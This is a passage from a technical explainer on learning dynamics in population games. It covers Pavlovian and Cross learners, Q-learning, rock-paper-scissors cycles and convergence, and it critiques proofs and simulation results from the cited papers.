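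The equation also has a rest point at p̄ = 0, where everybody plays action 2. Pinasco and colleagues prove that this rest point is unstable in finite populations too. They linearise the equations for N agents there and show that no eigenvalue is below 1 − 2/N. In their time unit, the exact eigenvalues are 2 − 2/N, the rate at which a small mean probability of playing action 1 grows, and 1 − 2/N, the rate at which small differences between agents grow. For two agents the second rate is zero, which agrees with the constant gap between two fixed opponents.

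In their simulations of the two-action game, all the agents learned to play action 1, at each of the three step sizes.

### When some agents never learn

Under the 2020 rule, the mean can stop well short of 1. Pinasco and colleagues computed an example with 1,000 agents and c = 0.1, solving the agents' equations numerically up to τ = 400 without simulating random matches. At the start, 300 agents never played action 1, and the other 700 played it with probabilities scattered at random between 0 and 0.3. The 700 moved to 1, but the 300 stayed at 0, where they go on losing 70% of their matches. The mean therefore rose from about 0.105 to 0.7, whereas the replicator equation would have taken it to 1.

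This is what their Theorem 5.3 predicts. If action 1 beats action 2 and a fraction 1 − a of the population starts at exactly 0, that fraction stays at 0 and everyone else converges to 1. To see why, write x for an agent's probability of playing action 1 and x̄ for the mean. The agent's velocity is proportional to

h(x)[x(1 − x̄) + (1 − x)x̄].

Neither factor is ever negative, so no agent's probability falls. Since the probability cannot exceed 1, it must approach some limit, and the velocity at that limit must be zero. The bracket is zero only if x and x̄ are both 0 or both 1, and h(x) is zero only at 0 and 1. A probability that starts above 0 can't fall to 0, so it approaches 1.

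The outcome depends on whether the 300 agents start at exactly 0. If they started at 0.0001 instead, then by the theorem the whole population would converge to action 1. The two populations would start almost identical and end up far apart. This is compatible with Theorem 4.3, which guarantees that populations that start close together stay close, but only over finite times.

Under the 2017 rule, the 300 agents would learn from their first defeats. With the same starting population, the first agents reach the edge after about 1.5 units of learning time, when the mean is 0.71. By then the agents who started at 0 play action 1 with probability 0.56, and they keep learning until they reach 1. So in this example, whether 30% of the population ever learns the better action depends on how the rule treats the edge.

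The factor h(x) also slows the other agents. If they all start at 0.1, the mean takes about 22 units of learning time to reach 0.9 with c = 0.1, ten times as long as under the 2017 rule. Near the end, h(x) shrinks along with the remaining distance, so that distance falls like 1/(2τ) rather than exponentially.

### Rock-paper-scissors: a cycle that closed in

In rock-paper-scissors the growth rates of the mean strategy's three probabilities add up to zero, as they do under the replicator equation with equal stakes, so the product p̄_rock p̄_paper p̄_scissors never changes. The product is 1/27 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so a population that starts away from the equilibrium can't converge to it. Instead, it stays on the curve where the product equals its starting value. For example, a mean strategy that starts at (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) has a product of 0.0048. Its curve stays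 close to the edge, and each action in turn reaches a share of about 85%.

Pinasco and colleagues ran this game in 2017 with 10,000 agents who all started near (1/2, 1/2, 0) and played four million random matches with δ = 0.05. The mean strategy converged to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) rather than returning to its starting point, a result that Pinasco and colleagues call striking.

They suggest that it is a finite-size effect. They linearised the equations for N agents at the equilibrium and found that the eigenvalues were purely imaginary for every N they tested, so each agent should circle the equilibrium. They argue that random perturbations and different starting positions then scatter the agents around it, with their mean at the centre. Their snapshots after 5, 10, 45, 100 and 1,000 rounds show the agents spreading over the simplex in this way. In each round every agent in turn played a random opponent,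 so an agent played about two matches per round.

The agents do scatter, but this alone does not explain the convergence. The equation for the mean is closed, so scattering does not change how the mean moves, and differences between starting positions cannot damp its cycles. Scattering would pull the mean inwards if agents circled independently at different speeds, as runners on a track spread out until their average position is in the middle, but Pavlovian agents are not independent because each agent's equation contains the mean.

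Nor can differences in how often agents play, which the derivation from random matches already includes. Something must have broken the closed equation itself.

### Finite size, noise or the edge

The 1/N correction, random movement of the mean, or truncated steps at the edge could have done so. The size of each effect can be estimated roughly from the update rule, though Pinasco and colleagues do not make these estimates.

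| Quantity | Formula | In the 2017 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches per agent | 2 × 4,000,000/N | 800 |
| Learning time of the whole run | 800δ | 40 |
| One small cycle of the mean | π√3/δ matches | 109 matches |
| Largest possible effect of the 1/N term on a probability | τ/(2N) | 0.002 |
| Typical random displacement of the mean by the end | √(8δτ/(3N)) | 0.02 |
| Distance from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to the centre | √(1/6) | 0.41 |
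| Time for an agent to wander as far as the nearest part of the edge | 1/(8δ²) matches | 50 matches |

The run was long enough for about seven small cycles, or fewer large ones, which take longer. The 1/N term is far too weak to stop the cycles. Even if it had acted in the same direction throughout the run, it would have changed a probability by at most 0.002. The eigenvalues that Pinasco and colleagues computed, which take the 1/N term into account, also suggest that it does not stop the cycles. They are purely imaginary, so small displacements rotate without shrinking.

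Random movement of the mean is larger but still about twenty times too small, and it acts in the wrong direction. The product of the three probabilities is greatest at the centre, so it would have to rise to its maximum for the mean to get there. Each decisive match moves the mean by 2δ/N from the losing action to the winning one. The first-order effects of these steps on the product cancel on average, and the second-order effects always reduce it. Chance therefore lowers the product by a fraction of about 12δ/N per unit of learning time, which slowly drives the mean towards the edge.

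Equations like these approximate large populations well over finite time spans, as the textbook introduction *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* explains. Forty units of learning time is not long for 10,000 agents, because chance moves their mean only a little.

When the mean is at the centre, two thirds of an agent's matches are decisive, and each of those moves it a distance of √2 δ. The square of its distance from the centre therefore grows by 4δ²/3 per match on average. The nearest points on the edge, such as (0, 1/2, 1/2), are at a squared distance of 1/6, so an agent wanders that far in about 1/(8δ²) matches, which is 50 matches for δ = 0.05. This is shorter than the 100 matches it takes for the standard deviation of one given probability to reach 1/3, because any of the three probabilities can reach zero first.

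So most agents would have reached the edge within the first small cycle, even if they had started at the centre. In the simulation they started near (1/2, 1/2, 0), with almost no probability on scissors. From there, only ten matches between rock and paper can reduce an agent's probability of playing rock to zero as well.

### How truncation pulls the mean inwards

When paper beats rock, both players should move probability δ from rock to paper, but an agent whose probability of rock is already zero can't. So rock loses less, and paper gains less, than the mean equation predicts. The rarer rock is, the more agents have none of it, and the larger the share of its losses that truncation cancels. Truncation therefore reduces the losses of rare actions most, which pushes the mean towards the centre.

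A case small enough to solve confirms the effect. The population is infinite, which removes the 1/N term and the random movement of the mean, and δ = 1/2. If every agent starts with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2, only six mixed strategies are possible: the three corners of the simplex and the midpoints of its three sides. The table gives the moves of two of them, and the other four follow by renaming the actions.

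| Agent | Match | Chance | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Opponent plays paper | p̄_paper | Half rock, half paper |
| Always rock | Opponent plays scissors | p̄_scissors | Unchanged, as the agent has no scissors to give up |
| Half rock, half paper | One plays rock, the other paper | (p̄_rock + p̄_paper)/2 | Always paper |
| Half rock, half paper | Agent plays paper, opponent scissors | p̄_scissors/2 | Half rock, half scissors |
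| Half rock, half paper | Agent plays rock, opponent scissors | p̄_scissors/2 | Unchanged, as the agent has no scissors to give up |

In the remaining matches both players choose the same action, and nothing changes. The population is at rest when the agents are split equally among the six strategies. Linearising the equations for the six shares around this state gives −0.052 ± 0.38i per match as the slowest-decaying pair of eigenvalues. The imaginary part makes the mean circle the centre about once every 16 or 17 matches. The real part makes it spiral inwards, so each circuit reduces its distance from the centre to about 43% of what it was.

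If agents could always take the full step, the closed equation would hold exactly, even with a step this large, and the mean would not spiral. The damping therefore comes entirely from the two rows in which the agent has no scissors to give up and their counterparts for the other actions. A step of 1/2 is ten times the one in the simulation, so the calculation shows that truncation can produce the convergence but not how fast it would do so at δ = 0.05.

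Intoy and Pleimling (2015), in *Synchronization and extinction in cyclic games with mixed strategies*, model each agent as an urn of β balls, with one colour for each action. The agent draws a ball to choose its action. If it loses, it replaces that ball with one in the colour of the winning action, while the winner changes nothing. This is the version of the Pavlovian rule in which only losers learn, with δ = 1/β. It never needs truncation, because an agent that has just lost with rock must have had at least one rock ball.

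For many agents with many balls, Intoy and Pleimling recovered the usual equations for rock-paper-scissors. They also simulated two agents with ten million balls each, starting at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The two strategies approached each other exponentially fast, and the agents then went round the cycle together. In learning time τ, the gap between them shrinks like e^(−τ). Under the 2017 rule, it would stay constant as long as neither agent reached the edge.

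So agents can start far apart, learn from random matches and still keep cycling. This is evidence against differing starting positions as the cause of the convergence in 2017, but it does not show that truncation was the cause. With ten million balls, random wandering would hardly matter under either rule.

Intoy and Pleimling also found a stabilising effect unrelated to truncation. They placed agents on a ring, where each played only its two neighbours, and measured how long it took for one action to take over. With three balls or fewer per agent, this time grew as a power of the total number of balls, with an exponent between 1.77 and 1.93. With four or more, it grew exponentially, which indicates that the three actions coexist stably. This effect can't explain the 2017 result, since those agents met at random, but it would prevent a simulation with local matching from isolating the role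 of the edge.

### Runs that would decide

New simulations could settle the question if all the agents started at the same point well inside the simplex, such as (0.4, 0.35, 0.25).

| Run | If finite size or noise in the mean causes the convergence | If truncation causes it |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 | It weakens or disappears | It hardly changes |
| N = 10,000, δ = 0.005 | Noise weakens it | It starts only after several cycles |
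| N = 10,000, δ = 0.05, only losers learn | It remains | It disappears |

The run with a larger population is the most informative. A hundred times as many agents would make the 1/N term a hundred times smaller and the random displacement of the mean ten times smaller, but each agent would still wander to the edge in about 50 matches.

Reducing the step size tests the timing. With δ = 0.005, a small cycle takes about 1,090 matches per agent, while an agent takes about 5,000 matches to wander to the edge. If truncation is the cause, the mean should complete about four cycles with little change in their size before it begins to spiral inward. With δ = 0.001, it should complete more than twenty. Smaller steps also reduce the random movement of the mean, so this test alone cannot separate the explanations.

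A run with a million agents, each playing the original 800 matches, requires 400 million matches in total. The run with δ = 0.005 also requires 400 million if each agent plays 80,000 matches, which allows the same number of trips to the edge as before. Each run has a hundred times as many matches as the 2017 simulation.

In the third run only losers learn, which removes truncation without changing the form of the mean equation. It also makes agents drift back towards the mean instead of wandering freely. But the closed equation does not depend on how closely the agents cluster, so a continuing cycle would still be strong evidence against the first explanation.

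### The wealth model

Pinasco and colleagues built the model to study the distribution of wealth, and the convergence makes little difference to that. In their rock-paper-scissors runs, the loser of each match hands over a fraction ε of its wealth to the winner. With 10,000 agents who each start with a wealth of 1, the distribution settles close to a Gamma distribution with variance ε/(1 − ε). The formula follows from the average squared wealth V, which is constant once the distribution has settled. Agents are equally likely to win or lose, and independent opponents have an average wealth of 1, so the average changes in squared wealth from winning and losing must cancel: (2ε + ε²V) + (ε² − 2ε)V = 0. This gives V = 1/(1 − ε), and the variance is V − 1. Averaged over ten runs, the simulated variance was 0.1114 at ε = 0.1 and 9.0967 at ε = 0.9, compared with 0.1111 and 9 from the formula. Pinasco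 and colleagues derive the formula for agents who play the mixed equilibrium, but the same calculation works whenever all agents share a mixed strategy, because each then wins as often as it loses. The close fit therefore supports the wealth formula but is not evidence that the mean strategy had converged.

### Does the whole distribution repeat?

In their 2020 preprint, Pinasco and colleagues make a stronger claim about cycles. Theorem 5.4 concerns an infinite population playing rock-paper-scissors or a similar game with a larger odd number of actions. According to the theorem, if all agents stay where h(p) = c and the mean does not start at the equilibrium, the whole distribution of strategies repeats with the same period T as the mean.

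The equations near the centre contradict this. Write e for the gap between an agent's strategy and the mean. Subtracting the mean's equation from the agent's gives

de/dτ = c[e∘Ap̄ + p̄∘Ae].

Close to the centre, Ap̄ is almost zero and each entry of p̄ is almost 1/3, so the gap follows de/dτ ≈ (c/3)Ae. The displacement m of the mean from the centre follows dm/dτ ≈ (2c/3)Am, which is the same equation at twice the speed. In rock-paper-scissors the matrix A has eigenvalues ±i√3, so the mean turns around the centre at the rate 2c/√3 and completes a small cycle in T = π√3/c. The agents turn around the mean at half that rate, so they have made half a turn when the mean returns to where it started.

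Suppose two thirds of the agents start at the mean plus (0.02, −0.02, 0), and the other third at the mean minus (0.04, −0.04, 0). After one small cycle of the mean, the larger group is close to the mean minus (0.02, −0.02, 0), and the smaller group has also moved to the opposite side of the mean. The distribution therefore takes two cycles of the mean to return almost to its starting form. Only a distribution symmetric about its mean would look nearly the same after one.

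The error in the preprint's proof lies in how it solves the agents' equation. The proof writes the equation as dp/dτ = M(τ)p, where the matrix M(τ) depends on the current mean, and gives the solution as

p(T) = exp(∫M(τ)dτ) p(0).

This would be correct for ordinary numbers. It is valid for matrices if M(τ) commutes with itself at different times, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but these matrices do not commute.

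The formula also leads to a contradiction. Over one cycle the average of p̄ is exactly the centre, so the integral becomes (cT/3)A, and its exponential is a rotation about the centre by an angle of cT/√3. For small cycles, T = π√3/c, so the angle is π. This half turn would carry the mean to the opposite side of the centre, but by definition the mean returns to its starting point after time T. The proof uses the mean's return to infer that the exponential must be the identity, which is impossible for this value of T.

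A further problem with five actions is that the mean need not be periodic. The payoff matrix that Pinasco and colleagues give for this case has two pairs of imaginary eigenvalues, with frequencies in the ratio 2 + √5, or about 4.24. Because this ratio is irrational, a small displacement that contains both rotations never exactly repeats in the linearised equation.

These objections apply to the preprint. Pinasco and colleagues published the article in *Kinetic and Related Models* in January 2021, and anyone who wants to use or reject the theorem should first check its statement and proof there. Theorem 5.2, on the mean strategy, does not rely on the faulty step, so its prediction of a cycling mean in rock-paper-scissors still holds while all agents remain where h(p) = c.

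## Agents that learn only from their own payoffs

A Pavlovian agent must see what its opponent played. An agent that follows the Cross rule, which the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, needs to know only its own action and payoff. The mean strategy of Pavlovian agents follows a replicator equation, although no single agent does. A single Cross learner follows one on average, but the mean strategy of a population of Cross learners generally does not.

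### The Cross rule

Scale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1. An agent that plays action l and receives payoff u changes its strategy to

p_l* = p_l + δu(1 − p_l),  p_k* = p_k − δu p_k for every other action k.

After an agent receives payoff u, the probability of the action it just played moves a fraction δu of the way to 1, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion. With δ = 0.05, an agent with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) that plays rock, the first action, and receives a payoff of 1 moves to (0.525, 0.285, 0.19).

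The rule has no lose-shift component. A payoff of 0 leaves the action probabilities unchanged, and any positive payoff, however small, makes the action that earned it more likely. An action becomes less likely only when the agent plays a different one and earns a positive payoff.

To find the expected change against an opponent with mixed strategy q, consider what can happen to p_l. With probability p_l the agent plays l, earns (Aq)_l on average and gains δ(1 − p_l)(Aq)_l. With probability p_k it plays another action k and loses δp_l (Aq)_k on average. Adding these up gives

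δp_l [(Aq)_l − pᵀAq].

This is the right side of a replicator equation, with the agent's own average payoff in place of the population's.

The table compares this agent with a Pavlovian one, using the earlier example of an agent at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in a population with mean strategy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Changes are per match, in units of δ. The Cross learner receives 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

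| Action | Pavlovian agent | Cross learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Paper | −0.06 | −0.072 |
| Scissors | −0.12 | −0.008 |

Both agents shift towards rock. The Pavlovian agent shifts mostly away from scissors, because it often sees its opponents lose with scissors. The Cross learner shifts mostly away from paper, which earns it the least.

Adding a constant to all payoffs does not affect the expected change, as in the evolutionary replicator equation. But it makes learning noisier, because the agent takes larger steps towards whatever it plays.

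### Two learners over short and long times

When two Cross learners always play each other, each is the other's opponent. Let B be the second player's payoff matrix, with that player's own actions in the rows. In learning time, their average changes give

dp_l/dτ = p_l [(Aq)_l − pᵀAq],  dq_m/dτ = q_m [(Bp)_m − qᵀBp].

Biologists use the same pair of equations for two species, such as hosts and parasites, whose members play only against members of the other species. Here, each player's probabilities of choosing each strategy replace the shares of a species that use each strategy. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proves that the learning process converges to these equations in a continuous-time limit. As the steps become smaller and the matches correspondingly more frequent, the two players are increasingly likely to stay close to the equations'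 solution up to any fixed learning time. Börgers and Sarin presented the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

The theorem does not determine where the players eventually end up. For example, suppose both of an agent's actions always pay 1/2. The replicator equation keeps an agent that starts at p₁ = 0.3 there forever, because the two actions are equally good. The real agent strengthens whichever action it plays, so its p₁ changes randomly. The expected change is zero at every step, but p₁ can settle only at 0 or 1, where the steps vanish. The agent therefore has a 0.3 probability of ending up always playing action 1 and a 0.7 probability of ending up always playing action 2.

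Smaller steps only postpone this. The expected value of p₁(1 − p₁) shrinks by a fraction δ²/4 at every play, so with δ = 0.01 it halves in about 28,000 plays, or 280 units of learning time. With δ = 0.001, halving takes about 2.8 million plays.

Games with a mixed equilibrium are especially vulnerable, because the equations do not pull the players back to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the product of the two players' six probabilities stays constant, so players who start away from the equilibrium never reach it. Bauer and colleagues point out that an interior equilibrium cannot attract all nearby solutions of the two-population equations in any game, so plain Cross learners cannot learn such an equilibrium.

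### How spread slows a population

In a large population with random matching, an agent's average opponent plays p̄, so each Cross learner follows

dp_l/dτ = p_l [(Ap̄)_l − pᵀAp̄].

The last term multiplies p_l by each of the agent's own probabilities, so the rule fails the linearity test for a closed equation. The average of p_l p_k over all agents is p̄_l p̄_k plus their covariance, and the mean strategy follows

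dp̄_l/dτ = p̄_l [(Ap̄)_l − p̄ᵀAp̄] − Σ_k Cov(p_l, p_k)(Ap̄)_k.

The first part is the replicator equation, and the sum corrects for differences between agents. The sum is zero when all agents have the same strategy.

Suppose there are two actions, and half the agents play action 1 with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. The replicator equation would move the mean at 0.25 times the payoff advantage of action 1, but the population's mean moves at only 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 times that advantage, or 36% of replicator speed. It moves more slowly because agents at 0.1 rarely try action 1 and agents at 0.9 have little room to play it more often.

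The gap in speed narrows as the first group catches up. If action 1 always pays 1 and action 2 always pays 0, the mean reaches 0.9 after about 3.6 units of learning time, compared with 2.2 under the replicator equation.

The missing speed is the contribution of selection between agents. Hopkins (1995) explains in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation* that when mixed strategies reproduce, as in the model of Boccabella and colleagues, the mean changes at exactly the rate Σ_k Cov(p_l, p_k)(Ap̄)_k. The replicator equation is therefore the sum of learning within each agent and selection between agents. Cross learners do only the learning, because they never copy or replace one another.

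In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested a continuity equation for the whole distribution, which has the same form as the transport equation for Pavlovian agents. In one test, they simulated 1,000 Cross learners 100 times in a public goods game where defecting always pays 0.5 more than cooperating. The step size was 0.01, and the starting probabilities were scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average probability of defecting matched the continuity equation well. However, this is weak evidence for tracking the spread, because the initial variance is so small (0.01) that the ordinary replicator equation would overstate the initial speed by only 4%.

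### When spread changes the outcome

With two actions, the covariance term can slow the mean but cannot reverse its direction, because every agent that still mixes the two actions moves towards the one that currently has the higher payoff. Hopkins proves more generally that a wide class of learning and evolutionary rules follow the same path in two-action games, at different speeds.

With three actions, the direction can also change. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 always give payoffs of 1, 1/2 and 0. Half the agents play actions 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, and the other half always play action 3.

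| Action | Payoff | Mean probability | Rate under the replicator equation | Rate for Cross learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.031 | −0.063 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.188 | 0 |

Action 2 pays more than the population average of 3/8, so its share grows under the replicator equation. But the only agents who play it earn 3/4 on average and are switching to action 1, while the agents who would gain from switching to action 2 never try it.

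Such differences can decide which equilibrium a population reaches. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, derived the continuity equation for Cross learners and applied it to coordination games with three actions, where players do best by matching each other's actions. Lahkar and Seymour found that the equilibrium a population reaches depends on the variance of its initial strategies.

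For example, suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Half the population starts with probabilities (0.64, 0.35, 0.01) of choosing actions 1, 2 and 3, and half starts with (0.14, 0.01, 0.85), so the mean is (0.39, 0.18, 0.43). If every agent started at that mean, action 3 would be the most common and pay the most, and it would take over. In the divided population, agents in the first half mostly choose between actions 1 and 2 and soon shift to action 1, while agents in the second half hardly change at first. Action 1 overtakes action 3 after about two units of learning time, and everyone eventually plays action 1.

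In games with a mixed equilibrium, the spread in agents' strategies may never disappear. Lahkar and Seymour give a two-action game in which the mean strategy converges to the equilibrium while the agents remain different. Once the mean is at the equilibrium, all actions give the same payoff, so no agent has anything left to learn, whatever its own strategy is.

The spread can even grow as agents learn. Suppose agents earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 for choosing the same one, so the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). Half the agents start by playing action 1 with probability 0.1, and half with probability 0.5. Action 1 is rarer, so it pays more. Under the Cross rule's average equation, every agent's odds p₁/(1 − p₁) grow by the same factor. When that factor reaches 3, the two groups are at 0.25 and 0.75, the mean is 0.5 and learning stops. The gap between the groups has widened from 0.4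 to 0.5.

Two Cross learners can't settle at a mixed equilibrium, but the mean strategy of a population often can. According to Hopkins, the mean converges near an equilibrium that is evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that a small group playing anything else would do worse than the rest. Individual strategies need not converge. With a fixed step size, chance keeps moving individual agents towards always playing a single action, even after the mean has settled. If every agent does so, the population stays as it is whatever the payoffs, as Hu and colleagues noted in 2020, so it could no longer respond if the game changed.

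Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium that is not evolutionarily stable in this sense, and the mean strategy of a population of Cross learners circles it. The logarithm of the product of an agent's three action probabilities, averaged over all agents, stays constant, although the product for each agent no longer does. For any two actions, the ratio of their probabilities changes by the same factor for every agent, so two such factors determine the strategies of the whole population. These factors move around a closed curve, so the entire distribution of strategies repeats after each cycle. Pinasco and colleagues claimed that this also happens with Pavlovian agents, but it does not.

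The mean cycles more slowly when the agents are spread out. If a third of them start near (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a third near (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and a third near (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), a small cycle of the mean takes about twice as long as when they all start near the centre.

### Learners who add up their payoffs

Cross learners store only their current action probabilities. Under a rule the biologist Calvin Harley proposed in 1981, an agent instead keeps a running total of each action's payoffs and plays each action with probability proportional to its total. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) derives a continuity equation for a population of these agents in two-action games.

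Let S be the sum of an agent's two totals and g the current payoff advantage of action 1. On average, its probability of playing action 1 changes at the rate

g p₁(1 − p₁)/S.

This is the two-action Cross equation with a learning speed of 1/S. Agents learn more slowly as they earn more, because each new payoff matters less. Agents with the same strategy but different totals therefore learn at different speeds. Perepelitsa recovers a form of the replicator equation only by assuming that all agents have approximately the same total.

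Perepelitsa shows that in a game with a mixed equilibrium, the mean strategy converges to that equilibrium, while the agents generally keep different strategies. Learning keeps slowing down, but not enough to stop the mean short of the equilibrium, because S grows at most in proportion to time and speeds that fall like 1/t still add up to an unlimited distance. The printed equation for the distance from the equilibrium is missing a minus sign; as printed, it implies that the mean moves away.

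Agents may also forget, as in Perepelitsa's version, where each total decays at a rate μ towards a default level r, so S stays bounded and learning does not slow to a stop. With r = 0 and one action that is always better, all agents learn that action, and they learn it faster if they forget faster. Perepelitsa simulated 100 agents in such a game for values of μ from 0.5 to 10, with 20 runs for each, and measured how long it took 90% of the agents to play the better action at least 90% of the time. This time was roughly proportional to 1/μ.

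A positive default level changes the outcome. All agents then converge to the same mixed strategy, which is usually not an equilibrium of the game. If both actions have the same default, the strategy satisfies

μr(2p₁ − 1) = g p₁(1 − p₁).

In the simulated game, g is always 1. The agents would settle at p₁ = 0.62 with μr = 1 and at p₁ = 0.91 with μr = 0.1, although action 1 is always better. Forgetting towards a positive default removes the differences between agents, but it also keeps them playing the worse action some of the time.

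### Forgetting and Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard machine-learning method, also differs from the Cross rule in that it forgets. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q_l of the payoff from each action l. After playing l and receiving a payoff u, it changes Q_l to (1 − α)Q_l + αu, where α is a learning rate, and leaves its other estimates unchanged. It then plays each action l with a probability proportional to e^(βQ_l). A larger β makes it favour the action with the highest estimate more strongly.

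Karl Tuyls and colleagues, and separately Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield, modelled two Q-learners with a replicator equation that has an extra term. With r_l for the expected payoff of action l, it is

dp_l/dt = αβ p_l [r_l − Σ_k p_k r_k] + α p_l Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/p_l).

The extra term comes from the factor 1 − α, which makes the agent gradually forget old payoffs. The term favours rare actions and pushes the agent towards playing all actions equally often. If the payoff from action 1 is always g higher than the payoff from action 2, the agent settles where ln(p₁/p₂) = βg rather than at p₁ = 1. This matches the 2020 simulations by Hu and colleagues, in which the payoff from defecting was 0.5 higher than from cooperating and β was 2. The formula predicts a 0.73 probability of defecting, and the simulated population settled at around 0.7.

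The model can be wrong about how a population reaches its final state. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, trace its errors to two simplifications.

The model tracks agents' actions but not their estimates. It treats an agent with estimates (1, 1) and an agent with estimates (0, 0) as identical because both choose at random. But if both play action 1 and receive a payoff of 1, the first agent learns nothing, while the second becomes more likely to play action 1 again.

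The model also assumes that an agent updates all its estimates at every step. A real Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it played, so it is slow to correct its estimates for actions it rarely tries. The model is accurate if agents play many times between updates, because they gather results for every action.

Hu and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,000 Q-learners choosing between two computers, Mac and Windows. Macs give a higher payoff only if enough agents use them. In one version, the required share starts at 20% and rises to 50% after ten time steps. The replicator model predicted that the population would quickly switch to Macs, but in all 100 runs everyone ended up with Windows. The model probably got the outcome wrong because it overestimated how quickly the agents learn, and a population that learns more slowly cannot pass 50% before the threshold rises.

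The model also failed in a version with a constant threshold of 20%. About 25% of agents used Macs at the start, so Macs already had the higher payoff and the model predicted that their share would grow immediately. In the simulation, the share fell for about 50 steps before it rose. Most agents were playing Windows, so their low initial estimate of its payoff rose first. The dip disappeared with a smaller β, which made agents respond less strongly to their estimates.

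Hu and colleagues instead describe the distribution of estimates with a continuity equation. Its predictions closely matched the simulations in all the games they tried, but they warn that it may be inaccurate for populations of a few dozen agents.

Forgetting can help in games with a mixed equilibrium by turning endless cycles into convergence. Bauer and colleagues add a small pull towards a fixed mixed strategy to the Cross rule. If the pull and the step size are small enough, two agents using this rule get close to the equilibrium of any zero-sum game and return there again and again. They do not reach the equilibrium exactly, because the pull never stops. A weaker pull brings them closer but takes longer.

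In simulations of rock-paper-scissors and its extensions to five and nine actions, this rule approached the equilibrium every time, after 700,000 to 900,000 steps. Three more complicated rules worked with three actions but failed with nine. One of them, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, takes larger steps for rarely played actions, and it failed in some runs with five actions. Hu and colleagues list it as a case where the replicator model is accurate. Bauer and colleagues note that nobody has proved the link between this rule and its differential equation, and that other parameter values might restore convergence.

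### Large steps and chaos

A differential equation can also fail because agents adjust too much at once. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues studied this in *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, published in PNAS in 2025. A large population of drivers repeatedly chooses between two routes, and the cost of each route is proportional to its traffic. Let x̄ be the share of traffic on route 1 and b the share at which both routes cost the same. After each round, a driver who takes route 1 with probability x multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by

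e^(−a(x̄ − b)),

where a is the driver's learning rate. Drivers may differ both in their learning rates and in their starting probabilities. They need to know the cost of both routes, which a Cross learner would not. But if a is small, their probabilities follow the same kind of equation as a Cross learner's average change, with the factor x(1 − x).

Suppose route 1 carries slightly too much traffic, so that x̄ exceeds b by e. The next adjustment reduces x̄ by about e times the average of ax(1 − x) over all drivers. If this average is above 2, traffic overshoots b by more than e, and the swings grow. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the average stays below 2 whenever every learning rate is below 8. Bielawski and colleagues prove that under this condition the population converges from any starting point. The share of traffic on route 1 settles at b, but each driver's final strategy depends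 on where the population started.

Differences between drivers slow learning here too, which can make the equilibrium more stable. Suppose b = 1/2 and every driver has a learning rate of 10. If all drivers choose route 1 with probability 1/2, the average of ax(1 − x) is 2.5 and the equilibrium is unstable. If half choose it with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, the average is 0.9 and small disturbances die out.

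When all the learning rates are large enough and b is not 1/2, the population becomes chaotic. Bielawski and colleagues call a system chaotic if it has a large set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. In one of their examples, half the drivers have a learning rate of A, the other half have a rate of 3A, and b = 0.3. Traffic settles down when A is low, but goes through repeating cycles and chaotic fluctuations as A increases.

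Even then, average traffic over time remains predictable. Each round changes the logarithm of a driver's odds by −a(x̄ − b). Bielawski and colleagues prove that the sum of the deviations x̄ − b stays bounded, so average traffic on route 1 converges to b and the average costs of the two routes become equal. This holds only for the population as a whole. In the example with two groups, each group's average use of route 1 generally differs from its equilibrium value.

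## Rules that switch after a loss without copying the winner

Under win-stay, lose-shift in its usual sense, an agent changes its action when its payoff does not exceed its aspiration level, whereas a Cross learner never abandons an action because of a bad result. The agent need not switch to the action that beat it. Both rules use only the agent's own action and payoff.

### Two actions

Suppose that action 1 loses with probability c₁ and action 2 with probability c₂. In a large population, let x be the share of agents who play action 1. Each agent plays one match per unit of time and switches outright after a loss. The share 1 − x who play action 2 switch to action 1 at rate c₂, and the share x who play action 1 leave it at rate c₁, so

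dx/dt = (1 − x)c₂ − xc₁.

Agents with mixed strategies can learn gradually instead. Under linear reward-penalty learning, a win moves the probability of the action just played a fraction δ of the way to 1, and a loss moves it the same fraction of the way to 0. The probability p that an agent plays action 1 then changes as follows.

| Agent plays | Result | Chance | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
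| Action 1 | Win | p(1 − c₁) | δ(1 − p) |
| Action 1 | Loss | pc₁ | −δp |
| Action 2 | Win | (1 − p)(1 − c₂) | −δp |
| Action 2 | Loss | (1 − p)c₂ | δ(1 − p) |

In every row, the agent moves a fraction δ of the way to the action that an outright switcher would play next. An outright switcher would play action 1 next with probability p(1 − c₁) + (1 − p)c₂. The expected change in p is δ times the difference between this probability and p, which is δ[(1 − p)c₂ − pc₁]. In learning time, gradual learners follow the same equation as a population of outright switchers, for whom δ = 1.

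Under random matching, an agent's opponents affect c₁ and c₂ only through the mean strategy, and the expected change is linear in p, so the equation for the mean is closed. The change is linear because of the penalties. The two win rows alone give δp(1 − p)(c₂ − c₁), as under the Cross rule with payoffs of 1 and 0, and the p² terms in the loss rows cancel those in this expression. Penalties also shrink the gap between an agent and the mean at rate c₁ + c₂. No step can carry a probability past 0 or 1, so the rule needs no truncation.

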